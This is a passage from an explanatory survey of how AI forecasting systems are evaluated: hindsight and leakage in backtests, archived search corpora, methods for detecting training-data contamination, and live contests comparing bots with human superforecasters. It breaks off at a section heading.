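The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. One Daily Oracle question asks whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this without knowing that it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. As stronger evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any documents. It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%.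 DeBERTa can't have known about the events, so it must have picked up patterns in the questions. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for Metaculus, the same method reached only 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

News articles also rarely mention things that no longer exist. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed in early 2025, the correct answer is zero, but a program that writes questions from later articles is unlikely to include this one because few of those articles mention the company.

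### Many questions, few events

Ten questions about one government crisis do not give ten independent pieces of evidence. Whether the minister resigns, whether the coalition holds and whether the housing bill passes may all depend on a single vote. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

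independent ones. For 300 questions in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 55. FutureSearch's margin of 0.003 comes from redrawing single questions at random, a method that treats them as independent, so the true margin is probably wider.

Tests also reward overconfidence when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible winners of the presidential election. One who picks a winner and treats the result as certain does better than the honest forecaster half the time and much worse the other half. When many models take the same test, the top scorer is therefore probably one that guessed right about a few large events. Adding questions from the same months does not solve this, but repeating the test from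 several as-of dates helps.

### Shutting the future out

The easiest safeguard to run is a list of websites that the search tool may not open. Murphy's system includes one. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, block 14 prediction-market sites so that a model can't copy the market's price. Such a list doesn't protect against newspaper articles that were edited after the as-of date. Rather than block market prices, Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the market's forecast from the as-of date and scoring only how far the model improves on that forecast.

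A second model can check what the list lets through. Chai and colleagues gave their checking model the question, the as-of date and the correct answer, and told it to remove anything that was too recent or revealed the outcome. On 61 past questions, turning on this check lowered the scores of five forecasting models by 25 to 37 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Leaks probably explain most of the drop, but not necessarily all of it. A checker that knows the answer can also remove legitimate forecasts because they turned out right, which biases the remaining evidence against the correct answer. In one case, the checking model withheld a prediction of award nominations that a website had published two days before the announcement.

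Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving their checking model only the page and the as-of date. The model first strips out menus, advertisements and lists of related stories, then withholds the whole page if the rest contains later information or its timing is unclear. It withheld 16.0% of pages in 302,561 reviews. Checking for all their experiments cost about $1,200. When the same model reviewed 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it reached the same decision on 95.7% of them, and only 14 pages that had passed the first review now seemed to contain later information. But the same model can repeat its mistakes in a second review. Results from a live search engine also change over time, so nobody can exactly repeat a test that uses one.

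Other researchers save the pages in advance. For *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) stored tens of thousands of web pages for each question. The successor by Liptay and colleagues averages about 10,100 pages per question, all saved around the time the question was written. These pages can't contain the outcome, and every forecaster can search the same ones. But researchers have to plan the collection before the events happen, and the questions expire as newer models' training cutoffs pass those events. According to Wang and colleagues, the search tool still ranks the saved pages with live Google results, so hindsight can affect their order.

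Saved pages may also lack the decisive document. Liptay and colleagues ran their best agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They can't tell whether the information was missing, the agent reasoned badly or the outcome was unlikely.

Researchers don't have to plan ahead if they use an archive that grows independently of any question. Common Crawl also continuously collects news pages in an archive called CC-News, which two of the benchmarks below use.

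| Benchmark | Questions | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Liptay and colleagues | 1,417, asked in October 2025 | About 15 million web pages, saved for particular questions |
| Goel and colleagues | 330, settled from January to March 2026 | 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources |
| *WorldReasoner* | 345 | 14,141 articles |
| Wang and colleagues | 287, as of 1 July 2026 | 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles |

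Goel and colleagues release articles to the forecaster by publication date. Wang and colleagues use the date on which Common Crawl saved the page, which is safer because a copy saved in June can't contain an edit from July. They also use each Wikipedia article as it stood before the as-of date, and rank all documents by keyword matching. The main drawback of such an archive is limited coverage. Wang and colleagues' archive has news only in English and lacks many of the pages where companies and regulators make announcements.

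They also try to write questions without hindsight. Many questions come from calendars of scheduled events, such as company results and central bank decisions, and use a threshold that a fixed rule computes from earlier figures. One asks whether British economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the first estimate for the first quarter. They allow at most two questions about any one conflict. Some hindsight remains because the models that wrote the questions on geopolitics, sport, culture and weather, and some of those on health, could search the open web after the as-of date. The answer is yes for 62% of the questions.

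### Forecasts from an archive that cannot leak

Wang and colleagues used their archive to test whether dated documents improve forecasts when models can't see anything published after the forecast date. Eight models forecast all 287 questions, with and without search, and the researchers scored them on the Brier Index (higher is better). Searching the archive alone raised all eight scores, by 2.7 points on average. The gains ranged from 0.2 for the small model Qwen3.6-35B to 5.0 for Kimi K3, and models that read more pages generally gained more.

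Screened web search did slightly better than the archive for all eight models, by 0.9 points on average, or about 0.008 in Brier score. Any leaks that the checking model missed probably explain no more than this difference, and part of it comes from pages that the archive lacks. Web search helped most with questions about technology, health and culture, where the decisive source is often a company or a regulator.

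One question was whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July. Without search, the models gave this a probability of 0.60 to 0.83, in line with a long run of unchanged rates. With search, the models had articles from before July that reported a split vote on the bank's committee and hints from its governor, and every model gave 0.30 or less. The bank raised the rate. On another question, search found a public consensus that was wrong. Industry forecasts put the opening weekend of Disney's new *Moana* well above the question's threshold of $56.6 million, and the models gave a probability of 0.72 to 0.99 that it would earn more than that, but the film took $43.1 million.

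The benefit was less consistent on an earlier as-of date. Wang and colleagues ran 232 questions as of 1 March 2026 with an earlier version of their system, which allowed at most 20 searches and page reads per question instead of 100. The archive raised one model's score by 0.5 points and lowered the other two models' scores by 0.4 and 1.5 points. On 300 Polymarket questions from the same month, with up to 50 searches and page reads, the archive improved the scores of all three models tested by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

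## What a comparison before and after the cutoff can show

An archive of old pages keeps later information out of a model's search results, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. If a researcher sets the as-of date to June 2024 and the training data runs to December 2025, the weights may hold the outcome of every event in the test. Researchers commonly check for this by comparing the model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. This comparison can't reliably show whether the model remembered outcomes, although researchers usually conclude that it remembered some when the earlier scores are clearly better, and often treat the test as clean when there is no difference.

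A comparison can also split the data at the wrong date for some models. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) has 1,000 programming tasks based on questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, and compares 904 tasks from before June 2024 with 96 from after. Across 16 models, pass rates were on average 3.5% lower on the later tasks. The researchers call this a sensitivity check because the later group is small. But one of the models, GPT-5.4, has a documented cutoff of August 2025, so its training data may include tasks from both groups.

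### Fresher knowledge can look like memory

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes a backtest score as a mix of skill, recency and leakage. Skill, which the test should measure, is the ability to turn the information available on the as-of date into a good forecast. Recency is legitimate knowledge that varies with the distance from the cutoff. Leakage is memory of the outcomes. A model with a cutoff in January has nearly all the relevant news when it forecasts whether the minister will be in office in February, but it lacks ten months of news when it forecasts for December. Its December forecasts will tend to be worse even if it remembers no outcomes.

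To show this, the researchers ran the usual check on questions the models could not have memorised. They used 1,646 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, each with a crowd forecast made before the outcome was known. They subtracted the model's squared error from the crowd's, so a positive score means the model beat the crowd. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3, whose documented cutoffs run from September 2024 to January 2026. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff and split these into an earlier and a later half.

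Four of the five models scored significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, enough for someone looking for leakage to flag all four. MiniMax-M3's gap was 0.017, but its questions covered only March to July 2026. When the researchers limited every model to questions from those months, the gaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.017, and none was distinguishable from zero. The gap seems to depend more on the period a test covers than on the model.

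One objection is that a model's training data can extend past its documented cutoff, as *FinCutBench* found for two GPT models. Zhang and Stadie reply that a model with later training data would have kept its gap in the shared months. This offers little reassurance about GPT-5.5, because the shared months begin three months after its cutoff and leave out the weeks when such data would matter most. The objection matters less for GPT-5, whose questions continued for more than a year and a half after its cutoff. The questions may also have changed over time, so the experiment doesn't prove that ageing knowledge caused the whole gap.

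### Why more questions do not help

Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.15 on events before its cutoff and 0.20 on events after it. Three different explanations would produce these scores. The model may have remembered none of the outcomes but had more information about the earlier period. Perhaps its error on the earlier events would also have been 0.20, and memory of the outcomes lowered it by 0.05. Or the earlier events may have been harder, so that its error would have been 0.25 without memory, and memory lowered it by 0.10.

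In symbols, let g be the time from the cutoff to the date when a question resolves, which is negative for earlier events, and let x be the question's difficulty, for which the researchers use the crowd forecast. Then

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

Here m is the average error the researcher observes, m₀ is the error the model would have made without remembered outcomes, and L is the error that memory removed. Zhang and Stadie assume only that L is never negative and that it is zero after the cutoff. After the cutoff, m therefore equals m₀. Before the cutoff, adding the same amount to both m₀ and L leaves m unchanged.

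The inflation B is the average of L over the earlier questions. Since a squared error can't exceed 1, B can lie anywhere between 0 and the average of 1 − m, which in this example is 0.85. Scoring more questions gives a more precise estimate of the average of m, here 0.15, but doesn't narrow this range. Ruling out even an absurd inflation of 0.85 takes knowledge from outside the test.

### Equal scores can hide memory

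The same reasoning applies when there is no drop. If the error is 0.20 on both sides of the cutoff, the model may have remembered nothing, or the earlier events may have been harder to predict and its memory made up the difference.

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) had four models predict whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. Fezzi measured how well each model ranked the trials, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, and grouped the trials by when their results appeared in the public registry. Without the patient numbers, which reveal that a trial stopped early, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.915 on the oldest group and 0.886 on the newest. Every trial had reached its main completion date before the model's training cutoff, so none of the groups was new to it, and the similar scores are weak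 evidence against memory. When Fezzi showed the model only a trial's design, without its title, it returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, including 66% of the newest group.

The wording of questions also affects the result. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models did no worse on questions from after their cutoffs, and on average did 2.2 percentage points better. But on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of such papers, accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one set and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on another.

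They then took 40 papers known to be in the training data of the open model OLMo 2. For each question, they used a statistical method to estimate which training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. Rewriting a question can therefore weaken its link to the training text and shrink the drop in scores after the cutoff, even though the model was trained on the same source. This matters for news tests such as Daily Oracle, which also uses model-written questions.

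### How partial memory affects a score

A model can benefit from leakage without remembering the outcome outright. It may have absorbed a few later articles that lean one way. Zhang and Stadie describe this with a simple formula:

P = (1 − w) × P_honest + w × Y

P_honest is the forecast the model would make without leaked information, Y is the outcome (0 or 1), and w is the share of the leaked signal that the model absorbs. Suppose the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens.

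| Share absorbed (w) | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

A model that absorbs half the signal gets three quarters of the benefit, because halving the distance to the outcome divides the squared error by four. With b₀ for the honest squared error, the general formula for the gain is

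b₀ × w × (2 − w)

The gain also depends on b₀. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, the squared error would have been 0.01, and remembering the outcome perfectly could not have reduced the error by more than that. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on surprising events, provided the training text covered them well. If a model has been exposed to 10% of a test's outcomes, we can tell little about the effect on its score without knowing which 10%.

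The researchers tested the formula by deliberately including outcomes in training data. They gave two versions of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the same further training, which included news-style documents about forecasting questions, except that the documents stated the outcomes for one version and omitted them for the other. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its document. The version trained on the outcomes had an advantage in squared error of about 0.01 after one copy and 0.063 after 64, and no advantage on questions without documents. At 64 copies, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

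The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for seven of ten groups of questions. Its largest error was on the hardest questions, where it overstated the effect because the model absorbed less of the leaked signal than the formula assumes. Recency also had an effect, since the copy trained on documents without outcomes still beat the original model by 0.036 on the same topics.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

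Measuring leakage requires outside information about what the model's error would have been without it. The training cutoff can provide this. The model's knowledge should go out of date gradually, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error there estimates the leakage. For example, if the average error is 0.16 in the weeks before the cutoff and 0.19 in the weeks after, the estimated leakage at the cutoff is 0.03. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

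In the experiment with planted leaks, the copy trained on the outcomes had a jump of 0.052. The other copy's jump of 0.012 was within the margin of error. There was no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. But the average gain from memory was only 0.024 per question, less than half the jump. One reason for the difference is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" in general. This did little harm on the earlier questions, most of which resolved "no", but it hurt the model on the later ones and so increased the jump. The researchers therefore treat a jump as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, including such side effects.

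A real leak can also produce too small a jump. Some outcomes are nearly certain before the cutoff, such as an election with a wide lead in the polls, so the model can forecast them well without a leak even if they resolve after it. Training data also covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, as experiments by Fabre and colleagues showed, so the model may have few outcomes to remember from the period being compared. A missing jump therefore doesn't rule out heavy leakage about events a year earlier.

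Correcting the whole score also requires assuming that the trend after the cutoff extends backwards. When researchers did this for one version of GPT-4o on a set of dated programming problems, the correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve and the period they chose.

Zhang and Stadie found one clear jump among current models. They compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with those that two older OpenAI models had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at the December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The evidence is moderate, since only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff and jumps of up to 0.048 appeared at dates with no cutoff. A comparison with models from other developers gave a smaller jump for GPT-5.5 of 0.034, which could be chance. The same comparison found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1,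 Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4 at their own cutoffs, but it could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.077 to 0.111.

### Using a second model with a different cutoff

The other source of outside information is a model whose training ended before all the events in the test. Its scores can change only because its knowledge ages or because the questions change. If both models are affected equally, subtracting the second model's change leaves the leakage:

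B = (change in the tested model's error) − (change in the second model's error)

Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the second model's rises from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. The estimated leakage is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, and the corrected error on the earlier questions is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses only the change in each model's error, so the second model may be worse overall.

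The weak point is the assumption that both models are affected equally. An old, weak model may make such poor use of recent knowledge that its scores hardly vary with the date, and a normal decline in the tested model then looks like leakage. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose scores were 0.060 better before July 2025 than after. With GPT-5 as the second model, the estimated leakage was 0.020, which could be chance. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training cutoff is September 2021, it was 0.055. If the second model's normal decline is steeper than the tested model's, the comparison hides leakage instead.

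None of the five models tested this way showed significant leakage, though the test could have missed effects of up to 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. The test may also have missed leakage in Qwen3.5, whose developer gives its cutoff only as 2026. The dividing date, July 2025, may therefore fall well inside that model's training period, and the method can't detect leakage that is equally strong before and after that date.

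Fezzi also tested two models with different cutoffs on 136 trials whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 2025. The ranking score of Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.722 on these trials, down from 0.899 on the main set, and GPT-5.5's was 0.647, down from 0.844. Either memory helped the models less on the new trials or those trials were harder. Claude's training data runs to June 2026, so it could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the trials, while GPT-5.5 could not. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been larger on those 93 trials than on the 43 whose outcomes neither model could have seen. Instead, it was 0.010 on the 93 and 0.237 on the 43, so memory probably doesn't explain the difference between the two models. But only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early, which makes the 0.237 figure very uncertain.

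### Asking what the model remembers

Researchers can also test directly whether a model remembers what happened. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a company's share price had gone up or down on a given date, without showing it any news and with "unknown" allowed as an answer. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. A researcher could therefore learn little about the model's judgement from a forecast it made using the original headline.

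The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures the model's apparent recall. It fell almost to zero in the year after the model's December 2023 cutoff. Before the cutoff, the model's readings of headlines predicted share prices better for companies and dates with higher apparent recall. An increase of one standard deviation in apparent recall raised the predictive effect by about a third. This relationship disappeared in 2024. The researchers expected this, but the measure was near zero for almost every date that year, so there was little for the test to detect.

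Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, instead audit the reasoning a model writes before its forecast. A program splits the text into single claims and finds the earliest date on which the public could have known each one. A claim that was not knowable on the as-of date is a leak. The program then asks the model for forecasts with different subsets of the claims in view, and weights each claim by how much it changes the result on average. (These weights are Shapley values, which come from game theory.) The measure of leakage is

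leaked share = total weight of leaked claims ÷ total weight of all claims

For example, a forecast about the minister as of June might rest on the inquiry (weight 0.10), the coalition partner's demand (0.15) and a statement that the prime minister named a successor in October (0.25). The last claim is a leak, so the leaked share is 0.25 ÷ 0.50, or 50%.

The same paper describes TimeSPEC, a system that uses this kind of audit to prevent leaks. It searches with a date filter, removes claims that fail the audit, searches again to replace them, and makes the final forecast from only the approved claims. The researchers tested it with Qwen3.5-35B on ranking stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, estimating the salaries in basketball players' new contracts, and predicting US Supreme Court decisions. Each cell gives the leaked share, then the score (higher is better).

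| Task | Told to ignore later information | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rankings | 26.0%, 0.704 | 73.3%, 0.724 | 12.2%, 0.613 |
| Basketball salaries | 58.5%, 0.635 | 61.7%, 0.889 | 12.8%, 0.695 |
| Court decisions | 11.7%, 0.815 | 32.5%, 0.835 | 5.9%, 0.818 |

The scores use a different scale for each task, so they are comparable only within a row. On share rankings, a random order would score 0.5 on average. Nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic, and much of the model's apparent skill at ranking shares disappeared when TimeSPEC removed the leaks. Court decisions depend mostly on older law, and the audit barely lowered the score on them. Salary prediction is the most encouraging case for updating, because TimeSPEC did better than the model working from its own memory, even though it had far fewer leaked claims to rely on.

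The researchers treat the drop between the last two columns as a measure of contamination. It may be too high because the audit can throw out legitimate claims. For instance, the audit dates anything described only as "2023" to the last day of that year. The measure may also be too low because the audit can examine only what the model writes down. The weights still hold the outcomes when the model makes its final forecast, and a memory that shifts a probability without appearing in the reasoning has no effect on the leaked share.

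### What a news test can show about updating

A time-split test on news supports some conclusions about updating and not others.

| Conclusion | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On these questions, the model does worse the further an event lies beyond its cutoff | Yes | The test measures this directly |
| Adding documents changed the model's scores on these questions | Yes | The questions and weights are the same, and only the documents differ |
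| Scores fell because the model's knowledge went out of date | No | Lost memory or harder questions could have the same effect |
| The earlier scores are clean because they are no better than the later ones | No | Memory can offset harder questions, and rewording can hide it |
| Documents help more with later events because the weights have aged | No | Remembered outcomes leave documents less to improve on earlier events |
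| Updating will work as well in another period | No | The news, the questions and the quality of the archive can all change |

To support the third conclusion, a researcher needs to test a second model of the same design, trained on more recent data, on the same questions, as in StreamingQA and the original experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues.

The fifth follows from Zhang and Stadie's formula. Suppose that documents move a forecast free of leakage from 0.4 to 0.6 and the event happens. The squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20. If the model has also absorbed half the leaked signal, which pulls both forecasts halfway to the outcome, they become 0.7 and 0.8. The squared error then falls from 0.09 to 0.04, a gain of 0.05. Documents that are equally useful throughout the test would therefore seem four times as useful after the cutoff. Documents can also seem more useful before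 the cutoff than they are, because a document may help the model recall an outcome it would not otherwise have recalled. To measure what documents add, a researcher should therefore use events from after the cutoff.

Even then, the result applies only to the period tested. For example, the archive that Wang and colleagues built helped less consistently in the March 2026 test than in the July one, though the March test also allowed fewer searches. Only repeated tests can show whether the period or the set-up caused such a difference.

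### What changes when the model can search

Zhang and Stadie's estimates assume a frozen model without search. With search, the outcome of a question from after the training cutoff can still leak, because a web page can contain it even if the weights do not. Zhang, Chen and Stadie measured this leakage on 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs of all three models they tested. The leaked share was between 0.2% and 0.6% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-filtered search, where all of the leaks must have come from the retrieved pages. TimeSPEC reduced the share to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

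A jump in scores at the training cutoff can't reveal leaks of this kind, since search results contain later information about events on both sides of it. A comparison with a second model also becomes unreliable, because the two models write different queries and read different pages. One may find more leaked information than the other, and fresh documents may slow the decline of one model's scores more than the other's.

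A researcher can avoid most of these problems by testing the weights and the documents separately. To test the weights, the researcher can turn search off and use the methods above to estimate how much they leak. To test the documents, the researcher can choose questions that resolve well after the cutoff, have the model forecast each one with and without an archive that ends on the as-of date, and compare the two scores.

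## Forecasts recorded before the event

The methods in the previous section try to work out, after the fact, what a model might have known. A live test avoids this problem by having forecasters submit probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. The organisers lock the forecasts and score them once the event is decided. No training text or web page can contain the outcome when the forecasts are made, and the question writers have no hindsight either. Other people's forecasts can still leak, because a program with web access may copy a betting price.

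The main drawback is the wait for results. Metaculus opened the first questions of its summer 2026 contest for AI forecasters on 18 May and published the results on 1 December. Nobody can repeat such a test afterwards, because the outcomes are already public.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live contest that Murphy's system used as a source of past questions. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a program that updates a bank of yes-or-no questions every night. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The program creates dataset questions by filling in templates from public data, for example asking whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

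Every two weeks the program draws a set of questions from the bank. AI teams receive it 24 hours before the deadline, too late for people to answer by hand. The sets had 1,000 questions at first and now have 250 of each type, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger.

The score is a Brier score adjusted for difficulty, because models that enter at different times answer different questions. For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's squared error. New entrants appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days. That leaderboard allows any tools, and its prompts for market questions include the crowd's price from ten days before the deadline. A separate baseline leaderboard ranks models that are given no tools or prices.

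The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They answered one set of questions, in July 2024.

### How FutureEval works

Metaculus's FutureEval contest compares forecasting bots with professional forecasters whom Metaculus picks for their records. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after an hour and a half. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, with three days for each. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots, which submitted theirs in the last hour and a half of the professionals' window.

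Metaculus then combines each side into a team, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't earn its place by being lucky on the shared ones. If the answer is yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means the probability the bots gave the actual outcome was typically about 0.82 times the probability the Pros gave it, for example 0.49 when the Pros gave 0.60.

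### The standing in late 2026

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The figure has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. If Metaculus used its usual t-test, the p-value implies a margin of about 6 points either way, so either team could still be moderately better. The best individual humans still led, with four of the ten Pros beating every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

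Bastani and colleagues extrapolated in October 2025 that models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 against the hypothesis of equal accuracy, and those from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute says that the results fit parity better than outperformance, and that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

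The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament open to people and bots, though only people can win prizes. In the spring of 2026, a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621, according to a leaderboard in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville compares the Cups to exhibition matches. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first AI win.

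These systems forecast events that happened after their models were trained, so the results are encouraging for anyone hoping to keep a frozen model current. But a contest ranks whole systems, and a system may rank high because of a better model, fresher documents, a crowd price or the averaging of many forecasts.

### Same prompt, different models

In the spring of 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots to compare models, all with the same prompt. Most of the leading bots used the same news service, AskNews. GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort came first, with an average score of 11.3 relative to the other bots. At standard effort, with the same news service, it scored 4.6. Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of effort, and the higher level scored better for all eight. Much of a forecaster's score therefore depends on how well it uses information, as well as how recent that information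 is.

With current news in its prompt, OpenAI's o3 stayed competitive for most of a year as newer models came out. It was the clear winner among Metaculus's bots in the second quarter of 2025. In the spring of 2026 it still came fourth, with 8.5 points and an interval that overlapped with the winner's. We can't tell from this comparison how much the age of its weights worsened its forecasts, because the newer models also reason better, and a score relative to other bots depends on which bots enter.

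### The same model with and without search

Changing only the search is the cleanest way to measure how much documents help. In the spring of 2026, eleven of Metaculus's bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups, including none. The bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.5 points and the one with AskNews averaged 3.2. The AskNews bot scored higher than eight of the others, including the one without research. However, its interval was separate from those of only three bots, and it overlapped with the interval of the bot without research.

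This live test therefore found no clear gain from search for this model, though search may still help. The intervals were wide (−0.3 to 6.8 for AskNews), and comparing them ignores that all the bots answered the same questions. Subtracting one bot's score from another's on each question would remove differences in difficulty and could reveal a smaller gain. DeepSeek-R1 was also an old model by then, and the backtests in *WorldReasoner* suggest that newer models use search better.

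A live test from 2025, however, strongly suggests that search improves forecasts. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of its own analyses and about 80 outside works, covers the AIA Forecaster, a system in which models search repeatedly and a supervising model reconciles their forecasts. Without search, the system's Brier score in a live test was 3.6 times as high (lower is better). The full system scored 0.100 on 64 market questions in August 2025. If the comparison used the same questions, the version without search scored about 0.36, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 0.5.

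A loss that large must involve confident errors, since a model can limit its loss by forecasting near 0.5 when it lacks the news. Prediction-market questions also suit search well because many are nearly settled by the time a forecaster gets them, so one recent article can decide the answer. A search tool may also find the market's own price, in which case part of the gain attributed to documents comes from the crowd's forecast.

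### What the crowd's price adds

A market price reflects news that many people have already weighed, so a model given the price can make an up-to-date forecast without reading any news. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the top model on their main leaderboard in 2025, had mostly copied the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and 26 of 122 were identical to them.

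ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus (2026) analyses these runs in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, using the Brier Index, on which always answering 0.5 scores 50.

| Forecaster on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
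| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Across 30 runs, having the price improved the models' scores by a median of 15.7 points, but they still scored worse than if they had copied it exactly. Models without a belief state also did worse than copying the price in Murphy's backtest.

Of 527 forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. After Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, none did demonstrably better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to use the uncorrected values because other people had singled out these two beforehand. This is too generous to Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on the same leaderboard. Luck on those questions could have both drawn attention to it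 and produced the low p-value.

In the same data, the price that forecasters saw had a Brier score of 0.0843 on 3,175 settled questions, and the price on the deadline, ten days later, had a score of 0.0767. Ten more days of news and trading cut the crowd's error by 9%. The benchmark uses the later price to measure difficulty, so a forecaster can gain on a rival that relies on the prompt just by keeping up with the news.

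### Averaging many forecasts

Averaging reduces the random error in single forecasts, so it can improve a score without any new information. Metaculus's own bots make five forecasts per question with the same prompt and submit a combination of them. In the spring of 2026, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The gain of about 2.5 points is well within the noise of one season. It disappeared beyond ten bots because the additional bots were weaker. In the summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

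Averaging also helps partly because bots by different developers search different sources, so the combined forecast draws on more documents. The contests don't separate this from the other effects of averaging. In a survey of developers after the autumn 2025 season, bots with more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42 among 39 replies), but the developers who added sources may have improved other things too. Metaculus used another method, fitting a curve to its bots' earlier forecasts to correct systematic over- or underconfidence, which improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

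Developers combine all of these. In autumn 2025 the top five bots beat Metaculus's simple bot with the same type of model by 5 to 11 points per question. Over the same period, newer models raised the simple bot's score by about 0.9 points a month, so what the top bots added to the model improved scores roughly as much as nine months of progress in models. The rise from −20.03 to −0.26 reflects all these changes, so it can't show how much came from better use of recent documents.

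### One forecast or a series

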